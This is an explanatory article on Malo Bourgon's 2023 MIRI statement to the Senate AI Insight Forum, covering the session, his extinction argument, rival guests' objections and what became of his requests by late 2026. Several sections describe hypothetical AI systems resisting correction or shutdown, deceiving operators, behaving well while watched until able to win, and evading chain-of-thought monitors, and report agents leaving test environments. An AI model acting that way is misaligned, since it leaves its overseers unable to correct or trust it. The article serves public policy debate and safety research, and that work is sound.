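# Malo Bourgon's MIRI statement to the 2023 Senate AI Insight Forum

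## What was the AI Insight Forum, and what happened at its session on doomsday scenarios?

Malo Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) is a five-page document on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He submitted it to the United States Senate for a closed meeting on 6 December 2023. Bourgon is chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000, that studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. According to MIRI's *Malo Bourgon* page, he joined in 2012, shortly after finishing a master's degree in engineering, and was chief operating officer before becoming chief executive.

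In his statement, Bourgon told senators that developers would probably soon build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, that people would lose control of it unless they came to understand it much better, and that the most likely result was human extinction. He then asked Congress for specific laws and programmes. The statement is of interest because it combines a very severe forecast with concrete requests, and because three years have now passed, so both can be compared with events.

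Bourgon's statement is dated 29 November 2023, a week before the meeting. The organisers had asked participants for written statements of up to five pages, and Bourgon used all five. MIRI posted the statement on its website on 6 December as *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), with a short introduction he wrote, so some readers know it by the later date.

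Smarter-than-human AI is Bourgon's phrase for AI that surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users want. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 when Bourgon wrote.

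### Why the Senate held closed forums

The meeting was the eighth of nine AI Insight Forums, a series that Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, had announced in June. In his launch speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he argued that AI would have changed into something else by the time Congress learned about it through ordinary hearings, where witnesses read opening statements and each senator then asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated subjects. Congress also had little legislative history to draw on, and in his words "experts aren't even sure which questions policymakers should be asking." He wanted people with opposing views to argue at one table while senators and their staff would "just listen", as VentureBeat quoted him. "Guarding against doomsday scenarios" was on his list of topics from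 the start.

Schumer hosted the series with three colleagues: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The forums only partly replaced hearings. Schumer said in the same speech that committees must continue to hold hearings and remain the main source of AI legislation, and a Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI the day before the first forum.

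The nine sessions ran from 13 September to 6 December and had 165 guests, according to *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023). Press and public could not attend. More than sixty-five senators came to the first session, where they could not ask questions. Its guests included Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby Congress "they can do that out in public" (Washington Examiner, *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*). Mike Capps, chief executive of the software company Howso and a guest at the seventh forum, defended the closed doors. He told Lazzaro that without cameras nobody was angling for a partisan television moment, and that around 80 congressional staff sat taking notes.

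Testimony at a hearing, unlike a written statement to a forum, may be given under oath. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings, and do so more often at investigative and confirmation hearings. The larger difference is the public record. After an open hearing, a committee must normally post a transcript or recording within 21 business days, so anyone can see which senator pressed a witness on which claim and how the witness replied. Senators often send written questions afterwards, and a committee may print the answers. The forums' hosts worked outside the committees, and there is no public transcript of Bourgon's session.

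Two other guests at that session, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, had testified before a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Hendrix (2023) published the exchange as *Transcript*. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared for the December forum, draws partly on his July testimony. By contrast, his spoken remarks in December are public only to the extent that he and others described them to reporters.

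### The setting in 2023

The idea that AI might end in catastrophe had reached Washington quickly. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it, as Murray recounted for the University of California. The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm, all of which Bourgon later requested in some form. Nearly 34,000 people had signed by December, including Russell and Bengio.

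A much shorter text followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement, signed by scientists and executives, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The statement committed nobody to any particular action, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign. Bourgon went further than either text. He wanted no smarter-than-human AI until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe to proceed, however long that took.

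### The session of 6 December

The eighth forum was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Schumer told the Senate that day that it would begin at 10:30 a.m. in the Kennedy Caucus Room (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*). Miller (2023) interviewed several of the guests for the website Tech Policy Press and gives the fullest account of the session in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. Of the seventeen participants, the largest group came from companies and investment firms.

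| Interest | Participants |
|---|---|
| Companies and investors | Vijay Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop), Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz), Rocco Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific), Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Aleksander Mądry (OpenAI), Andrew Ng (AI Fund), Robert Playter (Boston Dynamics) |
| University academics | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Renée Cummings (Virginia), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Alexander Titus (Southern California) |
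| Think tanks and nonprofits | Okezue Bell (Fidutam), Malo Bourgon (MIRI), Huey-Meei Chang (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown), Janet Haven (Data & Society), Hodan Omaar (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) |
| Organised labour | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO Technology Institute) |

The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* page has written statements from fifteen of the seventeen, all except Ballantyne and Chang. The room was fuller than usual with guests and congressional staff, but few senators came. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists only Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, both Democrats, as present for at least part of the session.

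Schumer and Young led the first hour, on long-term risks, and Rounds and Heinrich led the second, on possible solutions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) recalled the pause letter and said he wanted to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms", without causing panic, and to consider what guardrails, "if any", the country needed. The open questions he named included the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down. He also asked his guests for metaphors other than fire, nuclear power and electricity, the last of which Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, had used in his written statement.

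Schumer then asked each participant to give, in thirty seconds or less, a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common term for AI with human-level ability across most tasks. The question does not appear in his published remarks. P(doom) is researchers' slang for a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI leads to catastrophe for humanity; p(hope) presumably meant the probability of a good outcome. One participant called the moment "kind of surreal" in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, and said that people gave widely varying answers or declined to give one. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up but would not give his own number.

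Bourgon put his probability somewhere in the double digits. He told Miller afterwards that he saw little use in an exact figure, because the probability was unacceptably high whether "it's a coin flip, or two heads in a row, or Russian Roulette" (one in two, one in four or one in six). Owens Pierre (2026) reported in *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned* that Bourgon described going back and forth between 25% and 75% at a Yale event in April 2026.

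His spoken answer may look milder than his written statement because the two concern different things. In the statement, Bourgon called extinction the most likely outcome if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment. A p(doom) also includes the futures where they hold off or someone solves alignment in time, so it can be well below one half without contradicting the statement.

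Russell refused to give a p(doom). The threat "is not a probability, it's a decision problem", he told Miller, because the people in the room were deciding what would happen, whereas a weather forecaster can't affect the rain. Omaar, on the other side of the debate, also declined to give a figure. She said her p(doom) was close to her estimate for other hypothetical and unproven dangers, such as physicists making a black hole with a particle accelerator.

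According to Russell, several participants did answer zero, and they coincided "almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest in the matter". This is the most quoted remark about the session, but outsiders cannot check it because nobody has published the answers, and Russell was a party to the argument. The correlation could also arise because people who think the danger is small are more likely to put their money and careers into AI. And commercial interest had not stopped the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic from signing the extinction sentence in May. Russell's other complaint is harder to answer. He said that a person may be sceptical about a risk if they already know how to solve the problem, but that nobody in the room claimed to know.

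Hearing p(doom) in the Senate startled people in 2023, but by September 2026 the term had reached the general public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the alarm after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

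### Disagreement in the room, and Schumer's conclusions

Much of the remaining debate was about which dangers counted as doomsday risks. Bell told Miller that many in the room expected AGI, some of them very soon, and that the real disagreement was over whether it should be the main worry. He and others argued that discrimination and disinformation could grow into much larger problems, so work on present harms would also reduce distant ones. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* likewise reported a clear divide over the extent of the risk, with some attendees doubting that AGI would arrive soon. Young told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he would like a way to measure them.

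According to his own account on MIRI's website, Bourgon argued that coming general AI systems are a different sort of technology and that "we can't just use the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years." He also argued that people need a deeper understanding of how these systems work to avoid losing control of them.

The participants also discussed whether alarm about AI was sincere or served companies that wanted rules to keep out competitors, which critics call regulatory capture. Attendees told Miller that the group swiftly dismissed this suspicion. A week later, in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Ng (2023) praised the senators' attention to the subject but wrote that he was still nervous about lobbying and regulatory capture. He called the chance that a misaligned AI would accidentally wipe out humanity "vanishingly small".

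Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, ended with four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

- AI has both great promise and great danger, immediate and long-term.
- Competition among open-source developers could help to advance safety controls, provided that the leading developers take a more modular and open approach.
- Government must create and enforce guardrails, so that unscrupulous companies do not start a race to the bottom.
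- Research on alignment is key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should help to make it happen quickly and in the United States.

The point about alignment research is close to MIRI's concerns. The list leaves out licences for frontier AI, an international agreement to hold off, and control of AI chips, which were the core of Bourgon's written requests. Rounds said afterwards that the hosts had "five or six" bills in mind for the committees, but he didn't name any. The four hosts published a policy roadmap the following May.

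According to Axios, Schumer also told reporters that some participants he had expected to worry about catastrophic risks were less alarmed than he had thought, but he did not name them. Bourgon was encouraged that senators took the subject seriously enough to ask about it. Both impressions may be right, but the public record is too thin to test either. The press accounts come from the few guests who agreed to talk, each of whom chose what to repeat. They don't establish how many people answered zero, what the senators asked Bourgon, or whether anyone discussed the proposals in his five-page statement.

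## Why does the statement expect smarter-than-human AI to end in human extinction?

Bourgon set out his case in about two of his five pages. He did not number his premises, but the argument runs in seven steps:

1. AI has become general. Older programs each did one kind of work, such as playing chess. Large language models, which developers train to predict text, can write poetry, translate, program and pass many standardized tests.
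2. AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks may arrive within a decade, and possibly within a few years.
3. Progress will not stop at the human level. Once scientists automate a task, machines quickly and permanently outdo people at it. Bourgon expected the same for science, engineering, persuasion and "strategizing about how to gain power".
4. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.
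5. Developers "grow" modern AI instead of designing it, so nobody understands it well enough to align it.
6. Alignment is a surprisingly difficult technical problem, and solving it may take several generations of research.
7. If developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, the most likely outcome is human extinction.

Bourgon's confidence varies across the statement. In his opening summary, and again in a heading, he wrote that loss of control "will result" if developers build such AI with anything like present understanding. Later, he called loss of control only the "likely outcome" unless there are robust global checks. He described extinction as the "most likely outcome" of building such AI before solving alignment, and saw a "significant chance" that AI systems will pose an existential threat in the near future. Some of this variation is harmless because the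 claims differ, and the last is partly about timing. But "will result" and "likely" both describe loss of control under much the same conditions, and "will result" is the stronger claim. A senator who read only the summary would find more certainty than the rest of the document supports, so "likely" is the fairer reading.

### Beyond the human level

By late 2023 anyone could open ChatGPT and confirm that AI had become general. Bourgon committed himself to little on timing, since he relied on other researchers' opinions and called forecasting notoriously difficult. The induction from chess is weaker than these claims and matters more to the argument.

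The best critics of this induction share much of MIRI's worry. *The Problem*, an essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, appeared on MIRI's website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August. It repeats the induction in stronger terms, saying that AI vastly outstrips any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the LessWrong comments, one reader asked for a citation and listed chess, Go, essay writing and programming as counterexamples. A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbolic, and said that chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s but took about forty years to become seriously superhuman, while Go programs took about eight years from 2009. MIRI's own example starts from a later point, when Go programs went within a single year from never beating the weakest human professional to never losing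 to the strongest.

The forecast depends on the length of that interval. If AI stays near the human level for several years, researchers can study how misalignment arises and use the systems to work on alignment and guard against more capable successors. One critic thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely, and another put the chance of takeover at roughly 35%. In the essay, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. A defender answered that three years would not change what governments ought to do, and that hopes for the window depend on too many guesses. The defender may be right about policy, but the probability is still in dispute. The history of chess and Go is much better evidence that AI will surpass humans permanently, as Bourgon says, than that it will do so quickly.

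### The step the five pages leave out

To support the claim about control, Bourgon quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who said that less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. Bourgon cited a *New Yorker* article from November 2015 for the remark, years before large language models. He then pointed to the species that people have driven to extinction over the last 10,000 years. He wrote that people were not hostile to these species, but that human goals happened to conflict with the species' interests.

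The comparison shows that indifference and superior ability are enough to destroy a weaker party, but not that an AI system would have conflicting goals in the first place. Humans needed food and land before they could plan anything, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system and try to make it helpful. Bourgon's next point, that nobody understands these systems, doesn't establish conflicting goals either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A poorly understood system might be unreliable or harmless, and the statement doesn't explain why it would work against people.

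Bourgon's statement leaves out the part of the argument that a sceptical reader most needs, probably for lack of space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. MIRI applied the idea in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), arguing that more resources help with nearly every goal, so by default a very capable agent would have reason to take the resources people use, to deceive its operators and to resist correction.

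MIRI's *The Problem* supplies the missing argument, starting from the claim that solving problems over a long period is much the same as pursuing a goal. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has no desires, yet it responds to every obstacle with a new plan to win. A system able to finish long projects in an unpredictable world would need the same persistence. It would therefore treat people who try to interfere, change its goal or switch it off as further obstacles.

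MIRI next argues that the AI's goal will be wrong. Training rewards outward behaviour, and many different inner goals can produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. A companion paper, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, also argues that behaviour leaves so much about a system's goals open that developers should expect unintended ones.

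Conflict then follows because air, water, sunlight and land are scarce and useful for almost any purpose, and because people could threaten a powerful system by building a rival. To illustrate who would win, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than normal, or about two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI acknowledges that having to run experiments would slow them down, but not enough, in its view, to save anyone.

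Most of the disagreement is about the claim that AI would have the wrong goals. The chess comparison does not support this claim, because Stockfish pursues exactly the goal its programmers gave it. The claim therefore depends on the evolutionary comparison, which is weaker because developers can inspect and correct their systems, while evolution could not. MIRI replies that developers correct only what they observe, and that a capable system will behave well while observed. How soon that problem would arise is a matter of judgment. One critic on LessWrong gave about a 60% chance that, in the vast majority of contexts, AI would not scheme until some time after it had surpassed top human experts at nearly everything.

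### Three objections from the forum

The three objectors responded to the general idea that AI might end in catastrophe, not to this fuller argument, which Bourgon had not given them.

Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called fears of human extinction from AI "vastly overhyped" and wrote that he saw no plausible path to it. He thought most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen", and that nobody can prove a negative. He also listed motives for exaggeration, including nonprofits that raise money to fight dangers they have invented. He proposed instead writing out the steps of a disaster and multiplying their probabilities. For the next hundred years, he gave less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1 in 100 that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it,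 and less than 1 in 100 that it gains the means, which multiply to less than 1 in 10 million.

The result depends on disputed inputs. Ng's main support for his low first figure was that current systems already know people want them to obey the law, but MIRI worries about systems that know this and pursue something else. The steps may also be linked, because if companies train their systems by similar methods, a fault in one is more likely to appear in the systems that are supposed to catch it. If a reader puts each of Ng's first two steps at one half and leaves the last alone, the result becomes 1 in 400, which is 25,000 times higher. Ng said that the calculation was an illustration and that some of its assumptions were debatable. He was right, though, to ask for a sequence of events. Bourgon offered senators neither a scenario nor any figures to examine.

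Omaar (2023) objected mainly to the language of the debate. She thought the phrase "God-like AI", coined by the investor Ian Hogarth, cast scientists as reckless and polarised the issue. She also used the black-hole comparison from her spoken answer. People had feared that the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. It did not, and halting physics research because of that fear would have been a mistake.

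This part of Omaar's criticism doesn't apply to Bourgon, who used no religious language. The collider comparison does apply, but physicists had tested theories of what the machine would do, and cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. No comparable theory or natural record exists for smarter-than-human AI. Omaar wrote that policymakers cannot tell which experts are right, but she did not conclude that Congress should ignore the risk. She suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, test for it and prepare a plan in case anyone built it. Its warning would be valuable if AI stays near the human level for some time, but would come late if AI passes that level as quickly as Bourgon expects.

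In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) wanted Congress to start with harms that people already suffer, such as false arrests, racially biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits. She called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Politicians who acted against nuclear weapons knew what those weapons did to people and cities, but she saw no equivalent evidence for an AI catastrophe. She accepted that doomsday was a risk but didn't think it should have lawmakers' undivided attention.

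Haven's standard of evidence is a stronger objection to the last step of Bourgon's argument than to the earlier ones. Evidence of human extinction would come too late for legislation, but people can measure whether AI is becoming more capable, whether researchers understand it and whether it obeys its developers. Bourgon wanted AI to "want what we want", and Haven asked who "we" were, which he had not addressed. She pointed out that a perfectly aligned system could serve a malign government or a company's profits. He has since granted the point. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that even after solving the safety problems, people would have to settle who controls such systems.

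### The forecasts against late 2026

Bourgon wrote that the AI of 2023 posed no existential threat, but that the danger would grow as systems learned to carry out complex tasks "without humans in the loop". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks something close to this. It rates tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), this "time horizon" doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours on software tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. The confidence interval for the second estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best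 model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that guess was much too low.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the tasks behind these figures are self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might be much faster.

The gains have continued since. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical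 arguments less well than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Bourgon's forecast that AI would match people at most cognitive tasks within ten years remains open after three. It is also unsettled whether his induction from chess will hold for research judgment, because training works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can when a chess game ends.

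AI progress has sped up, partly because of AI itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research on AI, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Bourgon did not mention this feedback loop in 2023, though *The Problem* does. The loop makes AI less likely to stay near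 human level for long, which favours his side of the dispute over speed.

Bourgon described AI systems as "black boxes" full of "trillions of fractional numbers", and quoted Hinton's remark on *60 Minutes* that "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things". This account has dated in one respect, because researchers can now see more of what happens inside the systems. In the podcast interview, the host, Spencer Greenberg, described a study that located parts of a model corresponding to emotions such as anger, and changed the model's behaviour by intervening on them. Bourgon accepted the correlations but said that nobody could yet look inside a system and understand how it works. He still regards this ignorance as the core of the case, and argued that without a remedy, developers are "papering over" the bad behaviour they happen to notice.

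A second source of insight is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out in ordinary language before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including Bengio, who sat at the forum with Bourgon, called it a new but fragile opportunity to catch a model intending to misbehave. For a while the evidence was encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, reported that models had little control over what their written reasoning showed.

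By November the company was less hopeful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes two trends. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and some later training can make models better at controlling the reasoning they do write down. The researchers called their measures of both trends imperfect, but expected monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

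The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI before release, reached a similar conclusion on 2 December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated in May. AI agents left their test environments more than once in 2026. The institute also wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that systems behave as intended, and that "Alignment is not solved." Bourgon's assessment on this point has held for three years, but that is little evidence about whether the work will take generations.

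None of this evidence directly tests the claims that smarter-than-human AI would escape control and that people would then die out, because no such system exists. Commenters on *The Problem* argued at length about whether weaker systems can stand in for it. A defender of MIRI's view compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. However slowly it grows, and however well its keepers know it when it is small, their methods must work the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. A critic replied that a difference in conditions proves little by itself, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He agreed that the danger is real if the system is working against its developers, because it could then behave well until it was able to win. Years of good behaviour therefore wouldn't show whether a system was working against them. Reading the system's written reasoning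 is one of the few ways to find out, and it is becoming less reliable.

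## What did the statement ask Congress to do, and what became of each request?

Bourgon's end goal was that nobody anywhere should build smarter-than-human AI until there is a broad scientific consensus that people fully understand the relevant phenomena and can safely proceed, and until developers can keep the systems away from "malicious or incautious actors". He did not ask Congress to enact this. In his preface on MIRI's website, he described his recommendations as possible "stepping stones". Several would only have Congress study or explore an idea, or fund research on it. A senator could reject the goal and still support some of the steps. Much of what Washington has done since supports such steps without adopting the goal, usually for reasons to do with China or cybersecurity.

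### Three groups of requests

Domestically, Bourgon ideally wanted a new federal office to monitor AI risks and license frontier AI development. He suggested that, until it existed, companies should have to run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can cause serious harm, such as by helping to make a weapon. They would report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had announced that month. If the results amounted to a national security emergency, the institute could stop the system's development. Congress could also clarify when AI companies are liable for damage and make rigorous testing part of their legal duty of care. He also wanted more public funding for research on evaluations.

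Bourgon did not think voluntary promises could replace these rules. He mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more capable models, but thought the financial incentive to keep going was nearly insurmountable.

The Senate's copy of the statement has two footnotes that MIRI's web version lacks. In one, Bourgon noted that AI executives admit they can't secure their systems against highly motivated states. This matters for his second condition because a consensus about safety would do little good if a foreign government could steal the model and ignore the consensus.

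The other footnote concerns President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Bourgon pointed out that it was unclear whether companies had to run any tests. If they only had to report results, a company could avoid reporting bad ones by not testing. The order's wording supports his point. Until official guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on certain dangers.

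Bourgon also wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone to build it on their territory until the scientific consensus formed. Members would use export controls to stop outsiders from importing advanced chips or acquiring the means to make them. To prepare, Congress could study whether to require or encourage owners to keep powerful chips in large data centres, in places where governments can enforce rules. It could also fund research on how to verify whether a cluster of chips is being used to develop AI.

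The hardware measures would be used to enforce the other proposals. Bourgon proposed a registry of advanced AI chips that records their location, owner, use and cluster size, and a bigger budget for the Commerce Department to catch chip smugglers. He also wanted the executive branch to explore an alliance that would confine all frontier AI hardware to a few large clusters under uniform monitoring, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. This would preserve the option of refusing to develop dangerous AI, an idea that MIRI later expanded into its "off switch".

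### Why compute is the lever

Bourgon considered compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, to be the main hard-to-obtain ingredient of AI progress. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but chips are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count.

An illustration gives the scale. The 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for the whole training of a model. Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, a round figure for a leading AI chip of that year, and that in practice a developer gets 40% of this. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so

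32,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.40 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 10^26 operations.

A developer would therefore need about 32,000 chips running for three months, which is hard to hide. Bourgon's statement itself set no threshold.

The order also set a reporting threshold for clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or 100,000 of these chips. The cluster in the illustration reaches about a third of that. Its owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster, whereas Bourgon's registry would have tracked the chips themselves.

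### Would it work, and who would decide?

Better algorithms make any limit on compute less effective. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given capability, the same model takes 16,000 chips and falls below the threshold. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, wrote that such progress is hard to measure but appears to be exponential and faster than the rate at which chips improve. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but would have to watch more and smaller clusters each year. Bourgon's plan to confine the hardware would work better than a fixed threshold, because inspectors would see what the chips were doing. It would still fail once developers could train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Controlling compute therefore gives alignment research more time, and Bourgon expected that research to need a great deal of time.

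A more immediate gap is that a company barred from importing a chip can rent one in another country. The 2023 order tried to address part of this by telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, which is why the House passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Bourgon's statement does not mention renting, though his proposal to keep chips where governments can enforce rules would address it.

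The coalition would also have to deal with countries that refuse to join. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Casado argued that heavy regulation would hand leadership in AI to China and harm American security and democratic values. Bourgon saw the same problem and proposed the coalition so that allies could pause "without just driving AI development to foreign competitors". He did not say whether China should be a member or a target. China would have every reason to build its own chip industry if it were a target, which is presumably why he also wanted to deny outsiders production capacity. As a member, it would expect the American military to accept the same inspections as its own. The rule against exemptions makes the offer fair to a rival, but a Senate majority would find it the hardest part to accept.

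Critics from opposite camps worried about concentrated power. Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, thought large companies would use licensing to shut out start-ups, a view that matched his firm's interests. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, wanted strict regulation but feared that one closed system far ahead of the rest could be seized by an authoritarian government or escape control, leaving nobody able to respond. Bourgon's few clusters would be less dangerous while building such a system is banned. But if scientists agreed it was safe to build one, whoever ran the clusters would have a large head start, and the statement has no plan for governing them.

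The largest gap is in the condition of a scientific consensus, because Bourgon did not say who would certify it, how broad it must be or what evidence would count. Experts at the forum could not agree on whether there was a serious danger, so a vote of specialists might have approved some projects that Bourgon thought lethal. If agreement had to be nearly unanimous, a small group could block the technology indefinitely. His requirement that people "fully understand" the phenomena is also very demanding. A licensing office could at least write down its tests and defend them in court.

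### What four other guests wanted

Bengio and Russell both put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do with new medicines. Bengio wanted companies to show that a potentially catastrophic system would be safe before they fully trained it, and regulators to hold a one-way off switch for it. He proposed that developers register advanced models, with compute as an adjustable proxy for danger. He also proposed that democracies fund several nonprofit frontier laboratories to work on alignment and defence.

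Russell asked for proof that systems are safe before their release. He conceded that "safe" was too vague a standard, so he proposed starting with red lines, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. Regulators would remove any system that crossed one, including every copy of an open-source model. Each of those copies would need built-in code to register itself and shut down on command. He also thought an international coordinating body was essential.

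Bourgon's interim proposal was milder than theirs on this point, although his final goal went further. Under the interim proposal, companies would test their systems but could continue unless the government found an emergency. Bengio warned against making the government responsible for finding safety problems, because companies have more reason to invest in safety when they must prove it.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered the company's scaling policy as a prototype for later regulation and made no detailed requests of Congress. He argued that safety researchers need to work on frontier models because some dangers may appear only near human level. This is a difficulty for a moratorium, since nobody knows exactly where the threshold is and the most informative experiments lie just below it. Casado opposed licensing and any limits on open-source AI. He also wrote that industry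 had recently "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions, but the problem was unsolved then and still is. A year later, Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, described him as having just campaigned successfully to defeat a Californian AI safety bill.

### What has happened since

| Request | Status in early December 2026 |
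|---|---|
| Office to license frontier AI | None. A June 2026 executive order rules out reading its testing section as authority for mandatory licences |
| Required evaluations, reported to the AI Safety Institute | No general federal requirement; testing is voluntary |
| Power to stop a dangerous system | No dedicated law. The Commerce Department used export controls against two models in June 2026 |
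| Liability and duty of care | Draft federal legislation |
| Money for evaluation research | The 2024 Senate roadmap supported it; a House committee advanced a bill to authorise funding for the renamed institute |
| Coalition that forgoes smarter-than-human AI | None. The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue |
| Wider export controls on chips | Partly met, with China as the target |
| Study of keeping chips in enforceable locations | No direct equivalent; a November 2026 rule covers some overseas data centres |
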